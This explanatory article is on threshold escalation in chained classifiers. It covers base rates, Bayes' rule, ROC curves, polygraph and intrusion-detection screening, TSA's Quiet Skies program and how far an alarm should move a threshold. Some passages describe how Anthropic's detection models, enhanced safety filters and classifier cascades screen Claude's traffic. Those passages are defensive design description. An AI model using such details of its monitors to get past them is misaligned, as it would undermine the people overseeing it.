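# Threshold escalation in chained automated classifiers: how upstream alarms affect false positives, and how to weigh the costs

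## What is threshold escalation?

Threshold escalation is the practice of making an automated classifier more sensitive because an earlier alarm has gone off. Here, a classifier is a program that scores each item it screens, such as a message, bag, payment or blood sample, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. With a lower threshold, weaker signs are enough to raise an alarm, so the classifier catches more of its targets but also flags more harmless items.

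Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, describes a deployed version in its help page *Our Approach to User Safety*. Its detection models flag potentially harmful content, and its safety filters may block Claude's response when those models flag a prompt. For users who repeatedly violate its policies, Anthropic may temporarily apply "enhanced safety filters", which make the detection models more sensitive. It may remove these filters after a period of "no or few violations". Anthropic acknowledges that its safety features can produce false positives and false negatives. It gives no figures for how many violations trigger the change or how much the sensitivity increases.

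The upstream classifier raises the first alarm, and the downstream classifier becomes more sensitive in response. The two may be separate programs or the same program on different days. For example, if an alarm from Anthropic's detection models counts as a violation, Monday's alarm can change how the same models treat the same user on Tuesday.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most of the vocabulary is shared with medical diagnosis, so a medical example is the easiest way to introduce it. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the fluid pressure in a patient's eye as the score in a test for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. In the paper's hypothetical population, everyone with a reading below 10 is healthy and everyone with a reading above 40 has the disease, but readings in between occur in both groups, so no threshold classifies everyone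 correctly. A threshold of 20 flags 90% of the people with glaucoma, but also 50% of the healthy people. Suppose a doctor applies this threshold to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of screened items that are real threats | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Detection rate | Share of real threats that the classifier flags (the rest are misses) | 90 of 100, or 90% |
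| False positive rate | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | 450 of 900, or 50% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are real threats | 90 of 540, or about 17% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | How many times more probable an alarm is from a threat than from a harmless item: detection rate divided by false positive rate | 90% ÷ 50% = 1.8 |

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. In this example the false positive rate is 50%, while 83% of the alarms are false. Precision also depends on how common glaucoma is among the patients tested. At a specialist clinic where 500 of the 1,000 patients had glaucoma, the same test at the same threshold would have the same detection rate and false positive rate, but its precision would be 64%.

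Lowering a threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), a longer paper by the same three authors, gives illustrative numbers. A radiologist who orders follow-up whenever the estimated probability of breast cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80% of cancers and falsely alarm 20% of women without cancer. Lowering the threshold to 2%, with no change in the X-rays or the radiologist's skill, might raise those figures to 95% and 50%.

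An ROC curve shows all such trade-offs at once by plotting the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for each possible threshold. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that comes from the method's use in assessing radar during the Second World War. The curve begins at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that nothing sets off an alarm and both rates are zero. It ends at the top right, where everything sets off an alarm and both rates are 100%. The radiologist's two settings are two points on the same curve, and changing the threshold moves between them. A better classifier has a higher curve. At the same 20% false positive rate, it might catch 90% of cancers instead of 80%. A test no better than a coin toss gives a straight diagonal line.

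When the threshold becomes more lenient, all the extra alarms come from scores between the old threshold and the new one. In the breast cancer example, 15 of every 100 women with cancer and 30 of every 100 women without it have scores in that band, so such a score is, taken alone, mild evidence of being healthy. Across all alarms, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 (80% divided by 20%) at the stricter setting to 1.9 at the more lenient one. An alarm from a classifier in its sensitive setting therefore gives an operator weaker evidence than an alarm from the same classifier in its usual setting.

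### What an alarm can set off

An upstream alarm can send an item to a second classifier whose threshold never changes. In this design, called a filter chain here, only flagged items go on to the next stage, and the system acts only if every stage flags the item. The best-known example is the fast face-detection program that Viola and Jones described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). The program divides a picture into a huge number of small overlapping windows, almost none of which contain a face; one test set held 507 faces in 75 million windows. The first classifier checks every window and needs very little compute. Viola and Jones could set its threshold low enough to pass every face in a validation set while rejecting 60% of the windows without faces. A positive result sends the window to the next, slightly more complex classifier, and a negative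 result at any of the 38 stages rejects it.

A filter chain reduces false positives. If a face detector has ten stages that each let through 40% of non-faces, and their errors are independent, about one non-face in 10,000 will pass all ten. The chain also misses more faces, because a face has to pass every stage too. Ten stages that each catch 99% of faces catch about 90% together. Viola and Jones note that later stages have a harder job because the easy non-faces are already gone, and that at a given detection rate, deeper classifiers have higher false positive rates. The real reduction in false positives is therefore smaller than the multiplication suggests, but adding a stage can only remove alarms.

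Medical laboratories have used the same structure to test for HIV. A positive result on a relatively simple antibody test must be followed by a different, more sophisticated test. Swets and colleagues explain that this requirement exists to limit false positives.

A system can instead lower the downstream threshold for the item that set off the alarm. Suppose an airport puts every bag through an X-ray machine and then an explosives detector, which switches to a more sensitive setting for any bag the X-ray flagged. Bags that pass the X-ray still face the detector's usual setting, so the switch adds to the alarms the detector would have raised anyway. The number of extra false positives is limited because they can come only from harmless bags that the X-ray flagged, each bag can add at most one, and the effect ends when the bag leaves the belt.

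The remaining option is to lower the threshold for later items from the same source, which may be a user, an account or a site. The source then enters an escalated state, a period in which the lower threshold applies to everything it sends. Anthropic's enhanced safety filters work this way. This puts items that no classifier has yet flagged at risk of a false alarm, and there may be any number of them. If new alarms prolong the state or lower the threshold further, the number of initial alarms does not limit the number that follow.

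The source can be larger than one person. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to API customers (those who connect their own software to Claude) depend on violations across the whole account, which may carry messages from all of a company's users. If a threshold moved at the account level, one user's messages would change how everyone else's are treated.

Engineers use the word "cascade" loosely, which hides these differences. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses it for a sequence of increasingly capable and expensive models, and traces the idea back to the face detector. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on guarding Claude against misuse, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use it for two designs. In one, exchanges flagged by the first classifier go to a second classifier with its own threshold. The other also blends the first classifier's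 score into the final one, so a higher first score lowers the score the second classifier needs to flag that exchange. In ordinary speech, a cascade can also mean a chain reaction, which people fear from an escalated state but a filter chain cannot produce. "Escalate" is ambiguous too. When Cunningham and colleagues write that their system escalates an exchange, they mean that it passes the exchange on for a closer look, which need not involve moving any threshold.

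### Why escalate, and what could go wrong

The argument for lowering a threshold after an alarm is that the alarm makes a threat more probable, and a more probable threat justifies a more lenient threshold. Swets and colleagues give this as a general rule of diagnosis. Their second rule is that the threshold should be more lenient the more it matters to be right when the condition is present. They use HIV screening as an example of ignoring the first rule. Testers took thresholds designed for checking donated blood and applied them unchanged to low-risk donors, military recruits and visitors to methadone clinics, although infection rates differed enormously between these groups. Swets and colleagues argue that the high-risk groups should have had a more lenient threshold, even though it would have produced more false positives.

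An upstream alarm similarly places an item in a smaller group where threats are more common than in the general population. A system that uses this information can do better than one that applies a single threshold to every item. Escalation only moves the downstream classifier along its own ROC curve, but doing this for the right items can give the two classifiers together a higher curve than either has alone. How far to move it depends on the alarm's likelihood ratio and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

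For later items from the same source, the argument also assumes that past behavior predicts future behavior, which has some support. *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) observes that a comment is generally more likely to be abusive if its writer has posted more abusive comments before. Its method gives each user a "polarity", which is the number of clean comments minus the number of abusive ones, divided by the total. Someone with eight clean comments and two abusive ones scores 0.6. But the calculation uses a list of abusive words, so the history appears to come from an automatic count rather than a moderator's verdicts. A person who quotes an insult to complain about it could end up with a worse history than they deserve.

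People who work in moderation are more cautious about inferring intent from a user's record. One practitioner interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) agreed that most people who violate a platform's policies are not repeat offenders, and advised against assuming malice in everyone who breaks a rule. This is compatible with the premise that past violators are more likely to break a rule. Suppose that one user in 1,000 breaks a rule in a given month, and one in ten of those users breaks a rule again the next month. Then 90% of the violators do not reoffend that next month, yet a past violator is about 100 times as likely as an average user to break a rule. Whether that justifies extra scrutiny depends on how much it burdens the other 90%. Participants in the same study saw repeated violations as a much clearer signal of intent than a single one, which supports Anthropic's choice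 to reserve its enhanced filters for repeat violators.

Under threshold escalation, a false alarm can make the next one more likely. Suppose a harmless user sends 100 messages a day to a service that wrongly flags one message in 1,000. That user sets off a false alarm about once every ten days. If an alarm lowers the threshold so that the service flags one harmless message in 100, false alarms come about once a day. The user's behavior hasn't changed, but the account starts to look like a persistent offender's. A rule that counts alarms will treat each new one as confirmation, even though alarms at the lowered threshold are weaker evidence than the first alarm. If the threshold returns to normal only after a period with few recorded violations, the lowered threshold also makes such a period harder to achieve.

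The comparison with HIV screening fails here because, unlike a methadone clinic's infection rate, an account's alarm record depends on where the threshold is set. Under escalation, alarms lower the threshold, and a lower threshold produces more alarms. A related problem can arise even with a single item. Swets and colleagues warn that "including the same information twice would artificially double its impact" on an estimate. If the upstream and downstream classifiers both react to the same harmless feature, such as a chemical term in a student's homework question, the upstream alarm adds no new information, and lowering the downstream threshold because of it counts the term twice.

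The size of all these effects depends on the numbers, so an example helps. Suppose a service screens a million items a day, of which 100 are threats. Its upstream classifier catches 90% of the threats and flags 1% of the harmless items. A downstream classifier also scores every item. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless items and 3 for threats, and its usual threshold is 3.09. Suppose for now that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, so a harmless item flagged by the first is no more likely than any other harmless item to get a high score from the second.

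## Why are most alarms false when threats are rare?

In the example service, the upstream classifier flags 90 of the day's 100 threats and 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, which gives 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged items are therefore threats, or about 1 in 112 (a precision of about 0.9%).

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Bayes' rule explains this result, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an item is a threat are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Looking only at flagged items keeps 90% of the threats but just 1% of the harmless items. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 90% ÷ 1% = 90, which is the alarm's likelihood ratio:

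*odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio of the alarm*

In the example, 1/9,999 × 90 is about 1/111. Odds of 1 to 111 mean one threat in every 112 flagged items, which is the same 0.9%. With *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false positive rate, the rule can also give precision directly:

*precision = bD ÷ (bD + (1 − b)F)*

An alarm from this classifier is strong evidence, since it makes a threat about 90 times as probable. But 90 times a very small probability is still small. If one item in 1,000 were a threat, the classifier's precision would be 8%. At one in 100 it would be 48%, and at one in ten, 91%.

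When threats are this rare, catching more of them hardly improves precision. Detecting every threat would raise it only from 0.89% to 0.99%, whereas halving the false positive rate would nearly double it. For half the alarms to be true, the classifier would need a likelihood ratio of 9,999. At its present detection rate, it would have to flag only about one harmless item in 11,000 instead of one in 100.

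Overall accuracy, the share of items that a classifier gets right, can be high even when most alarms are false. The upstream classifier is 99.0% accurate. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 threats. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calls accuracy "completely irrelevant" to cybersecurity because it gives correctly ignored harmless traffic, which is abundant and has no value, the same weight as a detected attack.

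### A lie detector for 10,000 employees

The best-known worked example concerns the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. US agencies have used it to screen employees for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the expected results, at two thresholds, of testing a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies.

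| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Everyone who fails | 1,606 | 41 |
| Everyone who passes | 8,394 | 9,959 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The calculation assumes an "accuracy index" of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.50. The Council considered 0.90 better than real polygraph screening could achieve, so these figures are optimistic. The lenient threshold still flags about 200 loyal employees for each spy it catches. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies.

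The two thresholds are points on the same ROC curve. Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one catches six more spies and wrongly implicates 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. The Council also applies the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. In that group, the same change catches 3,000 more guilty people and wrongly implicates about 780 more innocent ones. An investigator might well accept the lenient threshold for the suspects but reject it for the employees, although the test is identical.

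If missing a threat is as bad as 100 false alarms, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each newly flagged batch of people contains at least one threat for every 100 harmless people. If the base rate falls tenfold, each batch contains about a tenth as many threats, so a score has to be about ten times stronger as evidence to be worth flagging. The best threshold therefore rises, which moves the best point on the ROC curve toward the bottom left. The table gives the best settings for a test with the Council's accuracy index, assuming that the scores of threats and harmless people follow normal curves of equal width.

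| Base rate | Detection rate at the best threshold | False positive rate at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.03% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the best threshold is so strict that the test reduces total harm by only about 2% compared with testing nobody. An upstream alarm with a likelihood ratio of 90 can help by moving an item from the bottom row of the table to roughly the 1-in-100 row, where a much more lenient threshold is justified.

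The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per detected threat far more than the test's threshold or accuracy does. In one of its examples, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 catches half of all liars. If half of the suspects tested are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If one in 1,000 employees tested is a spy, 0.4% of those who fail are lying.

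That comparison assumes the test works equally well in both groups, which may not be true. The Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to the questions much as liars do when others believe they are guilty. If so, prior suspicion would raise the false positive rate as well as the base rate, and a failed test would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Unlike HIV screening, polygraph screening has no follow-up test that is more accurate. The Council therefore advised agencies that kept using it to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, and never as grounds for action against an employee. Several agencies, including the Department of Energy, appeared to have chosen what the Council calls a "friendly" threshold, which few people fail. The Council warned that such a program would miss most spies, though it might still deter some.

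### Alarms in computer security

Intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for signs of a break-in, face even lower base rates. Stefan Axelsson made the argument in a 1999 conference paper and developed it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging evidence without considering how common the thing in question is. Axelsson's medical illustration uses nearly the same numbers as the running example and gives a precision of about 1%.

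Axelsson then considers a small computer site with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same false positive rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would be true. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% would be true. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks.

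The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the person who has to answer them. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in a device if half its alarms were false. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, many detectors had false positive rates ten to 1,000 times higher than the site could tolerate. A few came close to that rate, including one of those that look for known attack patterns. Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate in this analysis is an assumption, and the model also assumes that all intrusions are equally easy to detect.

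Twenty years later, Erbacher found that detectors which don't rely on known attack patterns had reduced their false positive rates by a factor of ten at best, while the volume of data had grown by much more. In Erbacher's example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day (a 2011 figure) and a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, which produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The figure is so high partly because it counts individual packets, and a single connection can contain thousands of them. Still, the example shows why a false positive rate that looks small in a research paper can be useless in practice.

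Erbacher also found that researchers calculate the "false alarm rate" in several incompatible ways. Some divide the false alarms by the number of harmless items, as Axelsson does. Others divide them by the number of alarms, which would give 99% instead of 1% in the running example.

The most detailed measurements come from a security operations center (the team that watches over an organization's computers) at a supercomputing facility in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million alerts that the center's network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022. The tool raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. They sorted the alerts from the later period by cause.

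| Cause | What happened | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker broke into a system or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | An attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | A rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | The cause remained unclear | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The share of alerts from true attacks is even less encouraging than it looks, because a single incident, in which an attacker got into a badly configured database server, produced 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks of the period produced 13 between them. The alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks over the four years. Those four came to light in other ways, such as through the owner of a stolen account.

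Precision here depends heavily on what counts as a threat. It is about 0.008% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. An alert about a failed attempt is still useful because it can show the center which address to block. An automatic system handled 45% of all alerts this way without human help, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. At Erbacher's rate of 12 an hour, reviewing them all would have taken about 140 people working eight-hour days.

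A benign trigger is an alert in which the rule matches what its author intended, but the activity turns out to be acceptable. It differs from a false alarm in the narrow sense, which is a mistake by the detector, such as a badly written rule that matches ordinary traffic. At the Illinois center, 2.7 million alerts came from outside security firms that were testing or auditing the network, and another 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitoring tool's own logging had failed. Yang and colleagues found that the most persistent "attacker" in the data, an address active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

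A more accurate score would not remove alerts like these, because the scanner was behaving like an attacker. Analysts need to know who is running it and why. Benign triggers matter for threshold escalation because they tend to recur. If a scanner sets off an alarm every day, a system that lowers its threshold after each alarm might never return it to normal.

The database break-in shows why escalation is appealing and why it is difficult. About a month earlier, the attacker had scanned the network on five days and set off five alerts. Yang and colleagues see an opportunity for early intervention in cases like this. But in the later period the center blocked attempts from 721,169 addresses, and only three attacks succeeded. A few early alerts from an address were therefore a poor predictor of which attacker would get in. Unusual combinations of alerts on the targeted machine looked more promising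 because all three successful attacks stood out on that measure, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

These figures describe network alerts at one research facility that is unusually open to outside connections, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) uses them to show the scale of the problem. The paper adds that analysts describe false positive rates close to 99%, which make sense only as a share of alarms, and that the usual response is to narrow the noisy rule.

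Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined many weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks in their evaluation with only two false positives, a precision above 99%. Combining alerts is sound because the likelihood ratios of independent alerts multiply, but precision also depends on how common attacks were in the data. Erbacher notes that test data usually contain far too many attacks, and gives an example in which they made up 40%. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traffic has a precision of 98.5% on such data, but its precision falls to about 1% when the base rate is 1 in 10,000.

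An alarm with low precision can still be useful, but its low precision limits how strongly anyone should react to it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, and that ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless.

### Quiet Skies

A US air travel program shows how hard it is to judge a screening chain when threats are extremely rare. On December 25, 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to set off explosives hidden in his underwear. He was not on the government's watchlist of known or suspected terrorists. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responded by writing rules to identify passengers who were not on the watchlist but might pose a higher risk. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains that a rule might, for example, select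 passengers in a certain age range on flights from a certain country.

Most of these rules applied only to flights into the United States. Some, known as Quiet Skies rules, also led to enhanced screening on a matching traveler's later flights, which generally meant a pat-down and a search or explosives test of their belongings. From March 2018, the agency also prioritized placing air marshals on these travelers' flights to observe them.

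The match was an upstream alarm that put the traveler into an escalated state. The state ended after a set period or number of flights, whichever came first, and the agency then moved the traveler to a "cleared list" that protected them from the same rule for a while. Since leaving the state didn't require a clean record, a false alarm at the checkpoint would not by itself have prolonged it. A software update once left 808 passengers on the list of escalated travelers after they should have come off it, and the agency noticed because it was monitoring the list's size.

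Evidence that the rules worked was thin. According to GAO, TSA had assessed them only by counting the Quiet Skies travelers who were later added to the terrorist watchlist. TSA officials said this count was hard to interpret without the rate for other passengers. A November 2020 audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General, *TSA Needs to Improve Management of the Quiet Skies Program*, found that TSA had not properly planned, implemented or managed the program, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Sends Letter to TSA Administrator on Quiet Skies Program*. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that TSA had set no goals or measures that could demonstrate effectiveness. According to the travel site The Points Guy, the audit found only one case between fiscal years 2015 and 2019 in which the program led to a passenger being denied travel.

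TSA disputed the conclusion that it had not shown the program made flying safer. Its administrator replied that 58 people monitored between 2014 and 2020 were later added to the watchlist, according to AviationPros' *TSA Program Kept Surveilling Some Travelers Without Reason, Audit Finds*. The agency argued that Quiet Skies travelers were about 30 times as likely as a random passenger to pose a high risk. This kind of comparison had been missing, and it suggests that the rules did better than chance. But it measures watchlisting, not attacks, and the extra attention may have helped put some of these people on the watchlist.

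Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem closed the program on June 5, 2025. She said it cost $200 million a year and had never stopped a terrorist, and she called it a "political rolodex" of the Biden administration (The Washington Times, 2025). In a letter to TSA, the House Oversight Committee (2025) cites the department's announcement, whose title includes the phrase "Failed to Prevent a Single Terrorist Attack in Its Existence".

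Much of the political dispute concerned Tulsi Gabbard, a former member of Congress who became Director of National Intelligence in 2025. Air marshals had observed her on at least five flights in 2024. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, says in its *Flash Report* that the observation began a day after she publicly criticized Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. The report also says that three Republican lawmakers matched TSA's rules after political activity. Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, claimed in its *Chairman Green Applauds Secretary Noem's Move to Dismantle Quiet Skies Program* (2025) that the program had ended up "functioning solely as a political watch list".

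Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, called the charge of politicization a lie. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025), he says that Gabbard's selection was automatic and that the process worked the same way under both parties, including during the first Trump administration. The disagreement matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because rules that select people for their politics have a likelihood ratio near one and add little but false alarms. But examples of people the rules should not have matched don't show how many real attackers the rules would have caught.

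A lack of foiled attacks can't show whether a passenger screening program works unless we know how many attackers there were to catch. If no attacker flew while the program was running, a perfect detector and a useless one would both have caught nobody. If one attacker flew, a program that stops half of all attackers would still have a 50% chance of catching nobody. With five attackers, that chance drops to 3%, and zero catches would be strong evidence against the program. An attacker who slips through will usually go on to attack, so a long period without attacks suggests that there were few or no attackers to catch.

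This argument is a better defense of the detector than of the program. If attackers are rare enough to explain why the program caught none, they may also be too rare for detection alone to justify its cost. Suppose that one passenger in 100 million is an attacker, that the rules select 10,000 people a year, and that TSA's factor of 30 applies to attackers too. About one selected traveler in 3.3 million would then be an attacker, and the program would select one about every 330 years. At $200 million a year, that is more than $60 billion for each attacker selected, and the search might still miss the weapon. The base rate and the number of people selected are invented, but any plausible numbers lead to the same difficulty.

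The program might also have prevented attacks by deterring people. Deterrence is hard to measure because someone who gives up on an attack leaves no more trace than someone who never considered one. It depends on what people believe about a screening program, which may have little to do with how well the program works. The National Research Council made this point about the polygraph. It thought the test would deter more people if they were unsure where the threshold was, but far fewer if they knew that nobody ever failed. Anyone could claim deterrence for a program that catches no one, so the claim needs separate evidence, such as a change in behavior when screening begins or ends.

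TSA could have learned more from events that are more common than attacks. GAO suggested using the results of checkpoint searches and the reports that air marshals file after each flight. Agency officials replied that they would first need a suitable comparison group. One may already have existed, because TSA's system also picks passengers at random for the same enhanced screening. If searches found prohibited items on Quiet Skies travelers no more often than on randomly selected ones, the rules would have added nothing, at least for that kind of risk. A higher rate would have let TSA estimate a rough likelihood ratio without waiting for an attack. According to GAO, TSA did adopt a new measure of effectiveness for Quiet Skies in fall 2020 and for its other passenger rules in May 2023, and it reports the results to its own intelligence leadership each year.

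## How far should one alarm move the next threshold?

How far an upstream alarm should lower the downstream threshold depends on how strong the alarm is as evidence and how well the downstream classifier separates threats from harmless items. In the example service, an alarm should lower the threshold from 3.09 to 1.59, according to signal detection theory.

### The evidence a score has to supply

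In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the rule by comparing the expected value of flagging an item with that of leaving it alone. A classifier should flag an item when the probability that it is a threat, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the probability that it is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm.

Suppose that a miss in the example service costs as much as 85 false alarms (how anyone arrives at such a figure is a separate problem). Flagging is then worthwhile when the odds of a threat are better than 1 to 85, which is a probability of about 1.2%. Since the odds after seeing a score are the odds before it multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio, the rule becomes:

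*flag the item if the likelihood ratio of its score > odds against a threat × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)*

The right-hand side is the bar that the score has to clear. For an average item it is 9,999 ÷ 85, or about 118.

The likelihood ratio of a score is the height of the threat curve at that score divided by the height of the harmless curve. The ratio is 1 at a score of 1.5, midway between the two means, where the curves are equally high. Each further point multiplies it by about 20, and it reaches 118 at 3.09, which is why the service's usual threshold is there. An alarm at this threshold has a much higher likelihood ratio, 464, because that figure averages over all scores above 3.09. The threshold itself depends on the weakest score that should still trigger an alarm.

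The rarity of threats and the cost of missing one pull the threshold in opposite directions, as Landy notes of airport baggage screening. When both kinds of score follow normal curves of equal width, the two effects simply add:

*threshold = d ÷ 2 + ln(bar) ÷ d*

Here *d* is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example *d* is 3, so the starting point is 1.5. The rarity of threats adds ln(9,999) ÷ 3, or 3.07, and the high cost of a miss subtracts ln(85) ÷ 3, or 1.48. The result is 3.09.

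### What an alarm changes

An upstream alarm with a likelihood ratio of 90 reduces the odds against a threat from 9,999:1 to 111:1. Because the costs stay the same, the likelihood ratio needed for a downstream alarm falls from 118 to 1.3. On the score scale, the threshold falls by ln(90) ÷ 3, or 1.50, to 1.59. For items flagged upstream, the downstream detection rate rises from 46% to 92%, and the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 5.6%.

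A change this large makes sense even though the alarm is wrong 99% of the time, because a flagged item already has a 0.9% chance of being a threat and the service should act at 1.2%. The downstream score only has to make up the difference. If the upstream alarm had a likelihood ratio above 118, every flagged item would start above 1.2%, and the downstream classifier would be used to clear harmless items rather than to confirm threats.

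The general formula for the move is short:

*fall in threshold = ln(likelihood ratio of the alarm) ÷ d*

The size of the move doesn't depend on the base rate or the costs. If a miss cost 850 false alarms instead of 85, the thresholds before and after an alarm would both be 0.77 lower, and the gap between them would still be 1.50. An operator who is happy with the usual threshold can therefore work out the move without specifying any costs, because the usual threshold already implies them. The move grows with the logarithm of the alarm's likelihood ratio, so a ratio ten times as large would lower the threshold by only another 0.77. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 1 shouldn't move the threshold at all.

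Dividing by *d* means that a weaker downstream classifier needs a larger move, since each point of its score is weaker evidence. A classifier too weak to be any use on the whole stream can still be useful on flagged items. With *d* = 1, the best usual threshold would be 5.27, and the classifier would almost never flag anything. After an upstream alarm, the threshold would fall to 0.77, and the classifier would catch 53 of the 90 flagged threats, with about 2,200 false positives. That is roughly 40 false positives per catch, fewer than the 85 that a catch is worth.

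The formula for the move assumes that scores follow normal curves. If real scores have another shape, the likelihood-ratio rule still applies, and an operator can use labeled data to estimate the ratio at each score, then set the threshold where the ratio crosses the new required value.

The absence of an upstream alarm is evidence against a threat. The upstream classifier raises no alarm on 10% of threats and 99% of harmless items, so the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 0.10. This raises the odds against a threat to about 99,000 to 1 and the bar to about 1,165, so the threshold should rise to 3.85. The usual threshold of 3.09 was a compromise for items whose upstream result was unknown, and neither group of items should keep it once the result is known. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues) describes the same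 pattern for people who work with an automatic warning, who should use two thresholds that are further apart the more valid the warning is and identical if it is worthless.

### Three policies over one day

A system could ignore the upstream result, adjust the downstream threshold only after an alarm, or also adjust it when there is no alarm. The table shows the average daily results in the example service, where the downstream classifier makes the final decision on all million items. Total cost counts each false positive as 1 and each missed threat as 85.

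| Downstream policy | False positives | Threats caught (of 100) | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3.09 | 1,001 | 46.4 | 4% | 5,560 |
| 1.59 after an alarm, otherwise 3.09 | 1,550 | 87.5 | 5% | 2,610 |
| 1.59 after an alarm, 3.85 after silence | 617 | 84.8 | 12% | 1,910 |

Lowering the threshold after alarms nearly doubles the number of threats caught but adds about 550 false positives. The policy that also raises the threshold after silence catches 38 more threats than the fixed threshold and produces 384 fewer false positives.

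It does so by accepting more false positives among flagged items, where each one comes with more catches, and fewer among passed items. Under the fixed threshold, 991 of the 1,001 false positives come from items that the upstream classifier passed, but fewer than five of the catches do. Raising the threshold for those items to 3.85 avoids 933 false positives and misses 2.7 more threats, or about 350 fewer false positives for each additional threat missed. Lowering the threshold for flagged items adds 549 false positives and catches 41 more threats, or about 13 false positives for each additional catch. A single threshold for all items could not achieve this, because moving it along the same ROC curve reduces false positives only by catching fewer threats.

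An operator who escalates after an alarm but never relaxes when there is none still gets most of the benefit. The remaining saving, about 700 a day in this example, is easy to overlook because it comes from items that raised no alarm.

A filter chain comes close to the best policy. If the downstream classifier scored only flagged items, with its threshold at 1.59, it would catch 82.9 threats with 559 false positives, for a total cost of about 2,020. Scoring the other 990,000 items at a threshold of 3.85 would catch two more threats and add 57 false positives. If the downstream classifier is expensive to run, two more catches may not justify the extra scoring. A filter chain that kept the usual threshold of 3.09 would do much worse. It would raise ten false positives a day but catch 42 threats, for a total cost of about 4,960.

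Acting on every upstream alarm without further checks would cost 10,850, more than the 8,500 cost of doing nothing and missing every threat. The alarms are valuable only because something else examines the flagged items afterward.

### Lowering the threshold too far

Each further drop in the threshold lets through items with weaker evidence, so each extra threat caught brings more false positives than the last. The next table shows the effect of lowering the threshold by different amounts, using only the 10,089 items that the upstream classifier flags, of which 90 are threats.

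| Threshold after an alarm | Move | False positives | Threats caught (of 90) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
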